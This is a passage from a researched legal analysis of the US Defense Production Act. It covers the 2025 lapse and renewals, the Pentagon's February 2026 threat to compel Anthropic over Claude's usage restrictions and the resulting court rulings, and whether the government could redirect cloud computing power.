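The best-documented disruption was to a federal investment in Trilogy Metals, a company exploring for minerals in Alaska. In October 2025 the Department of War, a secondary name for the Department of Defense since that September, announced that it would invest $35.6 million in the company. Trilogy disclosed that the deal, for a 10% stake, would close only after Congress renewed the DPA, according to Inside Government Contracts, a blog from the law firm Covington.

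The lapse cannot explain much of the delay in closing the Trilogy Metals deal. The deal also needed a review of foreign ownership, as *US Department of War to invest $35.6 million in Trilogy Metals* reported at the time. The Act was back in force by mid-November, and Congress had renewed it and the government had finished its review by the time the parties moved their target date from 31 May to 31 July 2026. *Trilogy Metals Extends Closing Date for $35.6 Million U.S. Government Investment* says they needed more time for the final documents.

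No known official report or contractor's account describes a military delivery delayed by the lapse. This is weak evidence that none was delayed, since companies rarely publicise late deliveries and the shutdown would have hidden many of the effects. Inside Government Contracts noted that agencies had no new funding for awards and had sent home many of their contracting staff. Even if Congress had renewed the DPA in October without ending the shutdown, most officials could not have used it to buy much.

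The government also kept the older laws on military orders that President George H. W. Bush had used during the 1990–91 lapse. Six weeks was probably too short to do serious damage, given those laws, the millions of existing ratings and the general expectation that Congress would renew the Act. A year-long lapse would be harder to manage, because old contracts would run out and agencies could not put DPA ratings on the new ones.

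### The two extensions

Under *Public Law 119-37* (2025), which ended the shutdown, officials were to read the sunset clause as if it said 30 January 2026, four months after the old date. When Trump signed the law, agencies had only 11 weeks of the extension left.

Congress seems to have backdated the extension. Section 119 treats the period the law covers as having begun on 1 October 2025. Section 125, which extended a court charge on people convicted of human trafficking and related crimes, "shall not apply retroactively". Section 130, which extended the DPA, has no such exception, so the general rule should apply to it. But backdating could not turn a refusal during the lapse into a crime, because the Constitution forbids retroactive criminal punishment.

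The second extension came in the NDAA for fiscal year 2026, P.L. 119-60. Trump signed it on 18 December 2025, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill S. 1071 Signed into Law* (2025). Section 8001 extended the DPA through September 2026, Manufacturing Dive reported. The amendment note in the U.S. Code shows that Congress changed only the date in the sunset clause, from "September 30, 2025" to "September 30, 2026".

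Scott and Warren, the leaders of the responsible committee, had proposed the same amendment in April. Congress took eight months, with a lapse in the middle, to adopt their one-line bill. SAFE, an energy security group, defended the short extension, saying it let the government use money from Trump's 2025 tax and spending law while Congress worked on a longer renewal. Congress had now renewed the Act twice in five weeks without settling any of the arguments about its scope.

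### An AI order and a reporting duty during a lapse

No AI reporting duty was in force in autumn 2025. But suppose Commerce had completed its quarterly reporting rule and kept it, and the Pentagon had placed a rated order in August for a year's use of a frontier model. Suppose also that the same developer was subject to both the rule and the order when the Act expired.

The developer has accepted the order, so it must keep supplying the model. If computing power runs short, it must still serve the Pentagon ahead of unrated customers. The Pentagon cannot use a new rated contract to demand a second model or a larger share of the developer's chips. If the August contract was a framework, officials could try to place a further order under it, but the legal doubts already described would apply.

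The result could change if the developer did not want the work. If the order arrived on 25 September, the developer would normally have had 15 working days to answer, until mid-October, so the Act could have expired before it replied. The Pentagon could argue that the duty to accept arose when the order arrived. The developer could reply that it had not entered into a contract or committed an offence by 30 September, so section 717(c) and section 706(b) had nothing to preserve. The developer probably has the better argument, but it would gain only a few weeks, since the Pentagon could send the order again on 13 November.

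The statute is less clear about the reporting duty. Under the proposed rule, the developer's next notice would have been due on 15 October, two weeks into the lapse. Section 705 is not on the list of exempt sections, which suggests that the duty ended with the rest of the Act. Section 717(c) would not preserve it, because a company does not "enter into" a duty that a regulation imposes. On this reading, the developer could skip the October notice, but the government could still pursue the developer for failing to send the July notice.

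But the extra two years in section 705's text would have almost no effect if the section expired with everything else, and courts try to avoid readings that leave part of a law without effect. Neenan and Nicastro's view that the power survives is therefore the stronger one. Under that view, the developer would still have to send its October notice and could face section 705's own criminal penalty if it wilfully refused.

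The government might still have trouble justifying some of its questions, because during a lapse there is much less of the Act to enforce or administer. With Title III expired, for example, the developer could say that Commerce no longer needed training plans to decide whether to support AI development. Commerce could answer that it was preparing for a renewal that nearly everyone expected. A judge would probably have accepted that during a six-week lapse, but it would be less convincing a year after Congress had deliberately let the Act expire.

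## The Pentagon's threat to compel Anthropic in February 2026

On 24 February 2026, three months after the Defense Production Act came back into force, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic to let the military use its Claude models for all lawful purposes. He gave the company until that Friday to agree and said he might otherwise invoke the Act to compel it. Anthropic refused, and the government blacklisted the company instead of invoking the Act, so no court has decided whether Title I would have authorized such an order.

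### The demand and the two refusals

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, under a looser usage policy than the commercial one. The policy allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon did not object to these terms at first. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

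That autumn the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth told officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, says they had 180 days to do it.

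Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had a different reason for each refusal. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he explained that he thought weapons that choose and attack targets without a human might one day be critical to national defence, but that today's models were too unreliable to run them. He objected to mass surveillance on principle, and that objection would apply even if the model worked perfectly. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, he wrote, and AI could assemble them into a full picture of anyone's life.

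### The threat and what replaced it

When Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised them. He said that if Anthropic did not agree by 5 p.m. on 27 February, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that shuts a company out of defence work. He might instead use the DPA to make the company provide Claude without the restrictions. The district court took this account from Anthropic's head of policy, and the government did not dispute it.

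Bloomberg Government's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) made the threat public the same day. Two days later the Pentagon seemed to be backing away from it. Its chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, warned that Anthropic would lose its partnership and become a supply chain risk, but AP noted that he did not mention the DPA. Amodei announced that day that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. By the morning of the deadline the company had also turned down what the Pentagon called its "best and final" offer, according to Nolan's *The Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO a ‘liar’ with a ‘God complex’* (2026).

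At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order on social media for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, adding "We don't need it, we don't want it". Hegseth then announced the supply chain designation. Lawfare reported that he also gave the military six months to switch to other suppliers, during which Anthropic was to keep providing its services.

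Amodei called the two threats contradictory because one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other treated it as essential. Judge Rita Lin, who heard Anthropic's case in California, later used the same argument against the government. The argument is a good answer to the claim that Anthropic might sabotage its own model, but a weaker one to the claim that the Pentagon had come to depend on a supplier it could not control. A product can be risky to rely on because it is hard to replace.

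No official is known to have explained why the Pentagon dropped the DPA. An order under the Act would have tied the military more closely to a company whose conditions it resented, and probably led to a lawsuit over powers that courts have hardly examined. The day after the meeting, Rozenshtein suggested that Hegseth did not need to win such a case, only to make the threat credible enough to change Anthropic's behaviour. Within two days, the threat had failed to change it.

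### Where the dispute stands

Hegseth made the supply chain designation under two different laws, and Anthropic sued over both on 9 March. The results so far conflict:

| Law | Court | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10 U.S.C. 3252 | Federal district court, San Francisco | Designation unlawful, 27 August 2026 |
| 41 U.S.C. 4713 | Federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit | Designation upheld 2–1, 25 September 2026 |

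In San Francisco, Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and the Fifth Amendment by denying the company due process. She also found that Anthropic did not meet the statutory definition of a supply chain risk. When Lin (2026) temporarily blocked the government's actions in March, she wrote that the Pentagon could still stop buying Claude and switch to other AI providers by lawful means.

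The appeals court in Washington found "ample support" for the Pentagon's decision. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). The government had by then dropped its claim that Anthropic could tamper with Claude Gov after delivery. The majority relied instead on the company's control over training and future updates (the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She did not think the law covered "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (Formosa Deportiva, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, apparently a reprint of an ABC News story).

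The Pentagon needed only one valid designation, so it can still stop contractors from using Claude in their work for the department. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to rehear the case because it has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a weak basis for a forecast, but they show that the panel's decision may not be final.

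Meanwhile, the military has been replacing Claude. In September it was preparing to move all its classified AI work to other suppliers by October, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that on 20 November Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said the department was not using Claude for "war activities".

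Michael also complained that Anthropic's terms barred battlefield management and weapons development. This prohibition is much broader than the two restrictions in the court record, and he may have been describing the company's commercial terms.

### Who decides how the military uses a model

The Pentagon argues that voters, through Congress and the president, decide what the armed forces may do, that courts decide whether it is lawful, and that a software company has no role in either decision. In its view, if each supplier could add its own rules to the law, a commander would have to follow several sets of rules written by people nobody elected.

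Thayer (2026) made a practical version of this argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump. He wrote that the military cannot be sure what it can rely on when a supplier reserves control over lawful uses of a critical system. This concern would remain even if Anthropic's two restrictions were wise, because the company might later add a third.

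Anthropic agreed that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and said it had never objected to a particular operation. It argued that a company may decline to sell a product for work it believes the product cannot do safely or considers wrong. Amodei accepted that Anthropic might lose the contract. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, and to keep Claude available on the existing terms until the move was complete.

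The radio station WFMD quoted Parnell as saying that the Pentagon had no interest in either disputed use and that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal anyway. But the purchases of personal data that worried Amodei are often legal, and a clause permitting "all lawful uses" would have allowed the military to analyse that data with Claude, whatever its plans were in February. Still, if Parnell was right about those plans, the Pentagon would have given up very little by accepting the two limits. It seems to have objected mainly to letting a vendor set them.

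The government's deal with OpenAI is some evidence for this. Hours after the blacklisting, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a Pentagon agreement that he said respected similar principles on surveillance and the use of force. Lee, Loring and Ryan (2026), lawyers at Jones Walker, argued that the Pentagon had accepted from OpenAI what it punished Anthropic for demanding. This overstates the similarity, because by their own account OpenAI relied on technical protections and on placing its staff alongside the government's, while Anthropic had insisted on prohibitions in the contract.

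Both sides could have kept to their principles if the Pentagon had cancelled the contract and bought from another company. Those principles conflict only if the government insists on having Anthropic's product on terms Anthropic rejects. To do that, the government needs a law that lets it compel a sale, and Title I of the DPA is the obvious candidate.

### The grounds for refusing a rated order

Hegseth never issued an order, so exactly what he would have demanded is unclear. Amodei understood him to be threatening to force the "safeguards' removal", which could mean deleting two clauses from a contract or changing the model itself. The law treats these very differently, and both differ from an order that only gives the Pentagon priority over other customers.

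The Commerce Department's rules, in 15 CFR 700.13, list the cases in which a company may refuse a rated order. Three of them could matter to an AI developer:

- The buyer is "unwilling or unable to meet regularly established terms of sale or payment".
- The order is for "an item not supplied or for a service not performed".
- The company makes the item only for its own use and has not sold any for two years.

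A company can't use these grounds to discriminate among its customers. They are also default rules, which Commerce can set aside. Anthropic could have relied on them against Hegseth alone, but if the commerce secretary had set them aside, its defence would have depended on the Act and the Constitution.

The wording of section 101 gives Anthropic some support. It allows the president to make a company accept an order "for the purpose of assuring such priority", meaning priority over the company's other work. Anthropic could argue that an order intended mainly to rewrite the company's terms has little to do with priority. The government would answer that accepting an order means accepting its contents.

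### Priority access on the existing terms

The simplest order would have required Anthropic to serve the Pentagon ahead of its other customers, with the same model and the same two restrictions. If computing power ran short, commercial users would have had to wait. None of the grounds for refusal would have applied, since Anthropic already sold the Pentagon this service on these terms. Rozenshtein calls this use of the Act well established and says agencies regularly use it to buy software and computing services.

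Constitutional objections would also be weak. The order would regulate when Anthropic delivers a service it already sells, without requiring it to express or endorse anything. The rules would give Anthropic time to respond, and the government would pay for the service, which should satisfy due process in most cases.

Such an order would not have given Hegseth what he wanted in February, because Anthropic was already offering Claude on those terms. It could have been useful a few days later if Anthropic had responded to the blacklisting by cutting off the military at once. The Pentagon could then have used a rated order to keep Claude running during the six-month transition. Its lawyers would have had to explain why the government was compelling delivery of a product the president had just said it did not need, but the legal basis would still have been sound.

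### The same model without limits on its use

Rozenshtein thought Hegseth was most likely demanding Claude without the two contractual restrictions. Whether Title I allows this depends largely on whether the restrictions are part of the product or only part of the deal.

The government has a good argument that the two clauses are terms of the deal rather than part of the product. The district court found that the usage policy for Claude Gov was "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and could not see how the Pentagon used the model. Deleting the clauses would therefore have left the software unchanged, which makes it hard for Anthropic to argue that the order was for an item it did not supply.

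Anthropic has a stronger argument on the ground about regular terms of sale. Every version of its Pentagon policy contained the two restrictions, and its commercial policy was stricter, so it could show that it was not singling out the military. The government could reply that Anthropic's terms were negotiable, since it had agreed to drop most of the others, and that the rule was written with matters such as price and credit in mind. Anthropic's position is probably stronger, because the dispute concerned the two terms it had never dropped for the Pentagon.

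Commerce could remove that obstacle by directing Anthropic to accept, or the government could use its separate allocation power. Section 101 lets the president attach conditions to an allocation. On a broad reading, those conditions could include a ban on the supplier restricting lawful military use, which Commerce could impose by directive.

Anthropic could respond that allocation exists to divide limited supplies among users, as the government did with aluminium and copper during the Korean War. In February there was no obvious shortage, and Hegseth had said he had many other vendors. Section 101 does not require a finding of scarcity for an order like this one, but a judge might still doubt that overriding a company's terms was "necessary or appropriate" when the Pentagon could buy a similar model elsewhere.

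Experts disagreed about how the dispute would end. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, thought neither side's argument was "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein thought the breadth of the allocation language arguably favoured the government. His view carries extra weight because he later filed a brief supporting Anthropic against the blacklisting, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

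Others stress how little precedent there is. James Baker, a former chief judge of the Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, has documented that governments have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War. Joel Dodge, an industrial policy lawyer at Vanderbilt University, told AP that nobody had ever used the Act to dictate a company's terms of service. The major questions doctrine would make this lack of precedent more damaging to the government's case. An order without the two limits would be lawful on the plainest reading of the allocation power, but a court could easily reject that reading.

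#### First Amendment and due process

Selling software without a restriction does not require a company to say anything, which weakens any free speech argument based on Anthropic's statement to the court that giving up the restrictions would contradict its "deeply held values". In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), the Supreme Court upheld a law that denied federal funds to universities whose law schools kept military recruiters out. The Court added that Congress could have directly required the schools to admit recruiters, partly because the schools remained free to criticise the military. Anthropic would likewise have remained free to say that Claude was unfit for autonomous weapons.

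Anthropic would have had a better case if it could show that officials issued the order to punish it for what it had said. Lin accepted that argument about the designation she reviewed, but the appeals court rejected it for the other designation. A DPA order would have been harder to portray as punishment than a ban on doing business with the company, because the order's stated purpose would have been to obtain Anthropic's product, and Anthropic would have been paid for it.

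A rated order would also have given Anthropic more procedural protection than Hegseth's ultimatum did. Under Commerce's normal time limits, Anthropic would have had until 10 March to respond to an order placed on 24 February with the top DX rating, or until 17 March for one with the ordinary DO rating. It could have asked Commerce for an exception, but would normally have had to comply while it waited. Because wilful disobedience is a crime, Bullock expected a company in this position to comply under protest and immediately ask a judge for a temporary restraining order, which a court can issue within days.

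### A retrained model

The most extreme order would have made Anthropic change Claude itself so that it no longer refused certain tasks. Developers train a model to refuse some requests by rewarding some responses and discouraging others. Removing those refusals requires further training, and then tests to see what else has changed.

The Pentagon may not have needed this, because deleting two contract clauses would have been enough if the restrictions on Claude Gov existed only on paper, as Lin found. Katsas, however, relied on Anthropic's admission that it encodes restrictions into Claude. If those restrictions covered tasks the Pentagon wanted done, a new contract would not have helped, and the government would have had to seek the kind of order it has the weakest legal basis for.

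Anthropic would argue that a Claude retrained to drop these refusals is an item it does not supply. Baker's work supports this reading. He argues that the Act does not let the government make companies accept orders for products they do not ordinarily make, because Congress would have needed to grant that power clearly and did not. He notes that the Federal Emergency Management Agency and the Department of Homeland Security believe they have this power.

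The government's best reply is that Anthropic already adapts its models for national security customers, as it did with Claude Gov. In 2025 the company also worked with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention after the commercial model refused some of the agency's prompts. The Pentagon could describe retraining as similar work. The DPA's definition of "services" also includes developing a critical technology item, which could cover training a model.

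That argument makes the line between an existing product and a new one less clear than Lee and colleagues suggest. They argue that removing safety training produces a fundamentally different system that behaves unpredictably. Anthropic has loosened some refusals without producing an unrecognisable model. But the company has never sold a version for the two disputed uses, and it is reasonable to treat a model that must help select human targets as a different product from one that answers more questions about disease.

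Developers often use versions of their models that rarely decline requests for internal safety testing, and the Pentagon might try to demand one. The third ground for refusal seems to fit closely, since the company would have made the model only for its own use and never sold it.

The government would face practical problems too. Anthropic's researchers could resign rather than do the work, since section 101 does not cover employment contracts. Officials would also have to trust the company to do the training well, because it would be very difficult to prove that it had quietly done a poor job. The Pentagon's complaint was already that it could not trust Anthropic with the design of the model.

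The closest legal comparison is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, an old law that lets courts issue orders in support of their other powers. One magistrate judge, in New York, refused the request, saying the government was asking for authority that Congress had chosen not to give it. Rozenshtein points out that the DPA would give the government a stronger legal basis, because Congress wrote it to compel companies. He still expects courts to be reluctant to make a company build something that conflicts with its own product.

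Retraining would also raise the most serious First Amendment question. If choosing how a model responds is like an editor choosing what to publish, the government would be forcing Anthropic to express views it rejects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognised that some decisions by social media companies about what to show users are protected expression, but several justices questioned how far this protection extends to algorithms. The government could also argue that nobody would mistake the output of a model on a classified network for Anthropic's opinion. That is a fair argument about a targeting system, but Anthropic's claim would probably be stronger for a model that talks to the public.

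These obstacles make it unlikely that a court would have upheld a retraining order. Anthropic would not have needed to win the constitutional argument, because a judge could have rejected the order on simpler grounds under the statute and Commerce's own rules.

### General Motors and other compelled suppliers

Defenders of a broad reading of Title I can point to one famous case of a company making something outside its normal business. On 27 March 2020, when hospitals were short of ventilators, Trump directed the Secretary of Health and Human Services to use the Act to require General Motors to accept and prioritise orders for them. GM made cars and trucks and had never manufactured ventilators.

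But GM had already agreed to work with Ventec Life Systems, a small ventilator maker, and was preparing to build Ventec's machines at an electronics plant in Kokomo, Indiana. Trump accused GM of wasting time in negotiations with the government, but GM was not refusing to do the work. On 8 April the department announced a contract for 30,000 ventilators at $489.4 million, or about $16,300 each, with delivery by the end of August. GM and Ventec completed the order roughly on schedule.

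Had GM objected, it could have tried to argue that ventilators were an item it did not supply, because the health department's rules for rated orders contain a similar ground for refusal. It did not try, so no judge had to decide whether being able to make a product is enough to create a duty to make it. The other well-known orders leave the same gap:

| Order | A product the company normally made? | Was the company unwilling? | What the government changed |
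|---|---|---|---|
| Natural gas suppliers, January 2001 | Yes | Yes, many feared that California utilities could not pay | Who received the gas |
| General Motors, March 2020 | No | Largely not, though the terms were in dispute | What the factory made, and how soon |
| 3M, April 2020 | Yes, respirators | Partly, it opposed a request to stop some exports | How many the government could buy |
| Anthropic, threatened in February 2026 | Yes, but not for the two disputed uses | Yes | The terms of use or the model itself |

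The gas order is a better precedent than the GM order for compelling an unwilling seller, but it concerned a standard commodity. GM was willing to make ventilators, though its case is the better precedent for making something new. Neither order overruled a manufacturer's judgment about safety. GM and Ventec built the ventilators to Ventec's own design. An order to leave out an alarm that Ventec considered essential would have been a closer parallel to retraining Claude.

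Dodge told AP that no president had ever used the Act to make a company supply something it considered unsafe. This is difficult to prove because the Act's history is long and poorly recorded, but nobody in the dispute seems to have produced a counterexample. The GM order mainly shows that the government can use the Act to speed up a company that has already decided to help.

### The response in Congress

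Democratic Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim objected to the threat the day after the meeting, saying Congress had not passed the Act to give Trump and Hegseth "tools to extort American companies". They warned that using it this way would destroy its bipartisan support, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026). Warren had previously supported the Act, co-sponsoring the 2025 bill to extend it for a year.

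Many Republicans had called Biden's reporting duty an abuse of the Act, and using Title I against Anthropic would have been far more coercive. Some libertarians objected to both. Jennifer Huddleston, who had criticised the reporting duty before a House subcommittee in 2024, called the Pentagon's threats an overstep by the executive branch, according to the Cato Institute.

Representative Sam Liccardo's failed March amendment grew out of this conflict but concerned the blacklisting, so it alone might not have stopped a president from ordering a company to supply its technology. H.R. 7688, the House bill to renew and reform the Act, would place new limits on Title I but has not become law.

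Rozenshtein thinks Congress should deal with the underlying problem by setting rules for military AI, including autonomous weapons and surveillance. If the law barred the uses that Anthropic feared, the company could accept "all lawful uses" with little risk. That would be better than letting whichever side has more bargaining power set the rules, but Congress would have to agree on questions it has so far avoided. Congress could protect suppliers from compulsion with a much smaller change, by stating in section 101 that an order may not override a company's safety restrictions or require it to alter a product. Without such a change, Hegseth can repeat the threat for as long as Title I remains in force.

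## Whether the government could seize or redirect computing power

In February 2026 the Pentagon wanted a finished model. A president who wanted to train a model for the government, or to keep a company from training one, would instead need control over chips and data centres. People often call this "seizing" compute, a term that covers four powers with very different conditions. Three of them are in the DPA today, and the fourth, requisition, expired in 1953.

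| Power | Source | What the president must decide first | What the owner receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority: the government's order goes first | Section 101(a)(1) | That the order is "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense" | The usual price |
| Allocation: the government directs who gets the supply | Section 101(a)(2) | The same, plus scarcity and hardship if he controls the general civilian distribution of a material | The usual price for what it supplies, but no set payment for an order to stop |
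| Hoarding ban: nobody may stockpile a listed material | Section 102 | That the material is scarce, or that stockpiling threatens its supply | Nothing for the ban itself |
| Requisition: the government takes the property or its use | Title II, until 1953 | That the need was immediate and that no other source or fair means would meet it | Just compensation |

Section 101 lets the president allocate "materials, services, and facilities". The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel reviewed the definitions of all three in *Preemptive Effect of Defense Production Act Order on State Law* (2026), an opinion on an oil pipeline. Materials include components and products, which covers chips. Facilities include all types of buildings and "services relating to the use" of a building. Services include any effort needed for the production or use of an "industrial resource" or a "critical technology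 item".

A data centre is therefore a facility, and time on its chips is a service in at least one of these ways. The definition of facilities would still apply if a cloud company objected that an industrial resource must be something the defence industry needs, or that the president must designate a technology as critical before that term applies. A court would very probably find that the Act covers cloud computing, so the harder questions concern what the government may do with that computing power.

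### A rated order for 50,000 chips

Suppose the Pentagon places a rated order with a cloud company for the use of 50,000 H100-class chips for 30 days, and each chip averages 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s, or 40% of its maximum speed on 16-bit numbers:

50,000 chips × 24 hours × 30 days = 36 million chip-hours

36 million chip-hours × 3,600 seconds × 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s ≈ 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP

That is about two and a half times the computing power Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used to train GPT-4, but about a ninth of its estimate for Grok-3. A one-month order of this size would let the government train a capable model, though not one that matches the leading models of 2026.

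The order must support a programme on Commerce's approved list. The list includes military, emergency preparedness, homeland security and critical infrastructure work (Code of Federal Regulations, 2016), so a military AI project should qualify. The cloud company can't refuse the order on the grounds that it has already promised the chips to commercial customers. If it can't meet the delivery date for some other reason, it must offer the earliest date it can meet.

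Suppose the company has 200,000 suitable chips and 10,000 of them are idle. It must free another 40,000, and the rules leave it largely free to choose which unrated customers to delay. Those customers might include a drug company, a hospital's software supplier, or an AI developer in the middle of a training run. A developer that rented 100,000 chips and lost 40,000 for a month would fall 12 days behind, if the work could continue on the rest at a proportionate speed.

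The Pentagon pays the cloud company its normal rate. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, the bill would be $72 million. *A DPA for the 21st Century* (Baker, 2021) notes that nothing in the Act makes a company accept less than fair market value, but warns that nobody has defined that value well for an emergency. If a shortage had doubled the market price the week before, the two sides could easily disagree about the normal rate.

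The displaced customers would probably get nothing from the government. During the First World War, the government took a steel plant's entire output, and a buyer lost a valuable contract for some of that steel. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), the Supreme Court refused the buyer compensation because the government had taken the steel, not the contract. Section 707 would also stop customers from recovering damages from the cloud company for the delay, though their contracts might entitle them to a refund for computing time they didn't receive.

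Lawyers disagree about which claims section 707 bars. Baker, the former military appeals judge, thinks it does not bar tort claims, such as one by someone injured when a computer service failed. The Office of Legal Counsel reads it as overriding state liability more generally, including for torts. Until courts settle this, a cloud company would have a reason to keep serving medical customers and delay others instead.

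A rated order would work less well against a company that trains models on its own chips and never rents those chips out. Selling computing time would be a new business for such a company, so an order would raise the same doubts as the threat to make Anthropic retrain Claude, about whether the government can compel a company to provide a new product. Companies that already sell computing time to the public are the most exposed to a rated order.

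### Buying the chips outright

The government could also use a rated order to buy chips and run them itself. *Creating a Public Cloud through the Defense Production Act* (Dodge, 2024) proposed this as a way to build a publicly owned cloud without waiting for Congress to fund one separately. The president would buy the chips under Title III, use Title I to put the order ahead of private buyers, and pay from the DPA Fund. Dodge thought the several hundred million dollars in the Fund at the time would buy thousands of H100 chips.

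Buying the 50,000 chips in the example would cost $1.5 billion at an assumed $30,000 each, not counting buildings or electricity. The Defense Production Act Fund may hold no more than $750 million, half that amount, apart from the current year's appropriations. For a temporary need, renting chips is far cheaper and faster.

Dodge writes that the president would first have to find that chips were scarce. But that requirement applies to controls on the civilian market, and an order for a few thousand chips would not come close to being such a control. An order for most of a year's output might, because the government would in effect be deciding how many chips everyone else could have. Dodge accepts that government purchases could displace important private uses in the near term. He cites an expert consulted by the Government Accountability Office, who gave makers of lifesaving medical equipment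 as an example of those who might be displaced.

Officials may already have considered using orders of this kind as leverage. In November 2026 The Washington Post reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and his deputy, Steve Feinberg, had discussed using the Act to press Nvidia's board to reinstate Jensen Huang as chief executive, according to Tom's Hardware's *US defense officials considered using Cold War law to force Nvidia*. The Act does not let the government appoint a chief executive, but one unnamed source said the government could make Nvidia shift more of its production to military projects, which would reduce its profits.

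A Pentagon official said the conversations "never happened", according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Did the Pentagon consider using the Defense Production Act*, and the board brought Huang back without an order. If the report is right, it describes an improper use of the power. Under Section 101, an order must promote the national defence, and a demand for chips the military did not need would serve only to punish the company. Nvidia might have struggled to prove the lack of need in court, because the military can find a use for almost any number of chips.

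### What an allocation order could do

Congress told agencies in 2009 to publish rules on how they would allocate supplies, and Commerce's took effect in September 2014, under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to Defense Priorities and Allocations System Regulations* (2014). Each of the three types of order in those rules could apply to compute:

- With a set-aside, Commerce could make cloud companies hold back 20% of their H100-class chips for rated orders it expected to place.
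- With a directive, it could tell a company to move a data centre from commercial work to a military project. A directive can also make a company stop or reduce production of an item.
- With an allotment, it could limit a defence contractor to 10 million chip-hours for designing an aircraft, leaving the rest for other defence work.

*Allocation Actions*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, also limits these orders in ways that section 101 does not. Commerce may allocate only when rated orders can't meet defence needs, or when using them would severely disrupt the normal economy for a long time. It must spread the burden fairly among suppliers, so that none gives up a disproportionate share of the civilian market. Every order must have start and end dates.

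Commerce must also write a plan before it acts, which includes the suppliers, the percentages or quantities, the estimated effect on civilians and a written determination that the work supports national defence. To control the general distribution of a material such as chips, the Commerce Secretary must make a written finding of scarcity and hardship, and the president must approve it. Suppliers can't raise their prices or worsen their terms because of the order.

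Under these rules, Commerce could not use allocation to get the 50,000 chips in the example if a rated order would secure them. It could use allocation if, say, the armed forces suddenly needed a million chips and rated orders would strip a few cloud companies of all their customers. But Commerce wrote most of these limits itself and could rewrite them, since the statute requires much less.

### How often the government has allocated anything

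In 2021, Baker could point to only one use of allocation since the Korean War, the designation of commercial aircraft for military use in an emergency. He called the wording of the power "broad, if not breathtaking" and suggested that its breadth might make presidents reluctant to use it. He would have reserved it for moments such as a war or another country's sudden breakthrough in AI. He also said the government might one day need to allocate cloud storage and computing capacity, and urged Congress to clarify the law before then.

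Other agencies have explained how they might use the power. The Transportation Department has said it could make bus companies dedicate 40% of their fleets to an emergency, and the Agriculture Department has said it could send scarce milk to school meals, according to *Trump Wields Defense Production Act to Promote Fossil Fuels*, a brief by Dodge and Tucker (2026) for the progressive Roosevelt Institute. Reserving part of every cloud company's capacity would work much like the bus plan.

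A clearer example came on 13 March 2026, when the Energy Department ordered Sable Offshore, a Texas oil company, to "immediately prioritize and allocate" transport services on its California pipeline. State regulators had kept the pipeline shut since a spill in 2015. Because the order covered services from a single company's facility, it is a closer precedent for directing a data centre's computing power than the wartime allocation of steel and copper.

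Ten days earlier, the Office of Legal Counsel had argued that the power to allocate services includes the power to allocate "productive capacity itself", so the president can compel production as well as divide up what already exists. On that view, he could make a company that has never rented out a chip run a computing job for the Pentagon. The office also argued that courts probably can't review whether an order is necessary, because section 101 leaves that to what the president "shall deem" necessary or appropriate.

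Courts have not agreed about the Sable order:

- In April, Judge Donna Geck of the Santa Barbara County Superior Court ruled that nothing lets a company subject to a DPA order "violate other laws", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California judge rebukes Trump-backed plan that bypasses state authority* (2026).
- In August, federal judge Stephen Wilson ruled that the order overrides any state law that conflicts with Sable's ability to run the onshore pipeline. The Los Angeles Times' *Judge allows controversial oil company to continue pumping, strips California of oversight* (2026) reported that another federal judge, Dolly Gee, had recently read the Act more narrowly, according to a lawyer opposing Sable.

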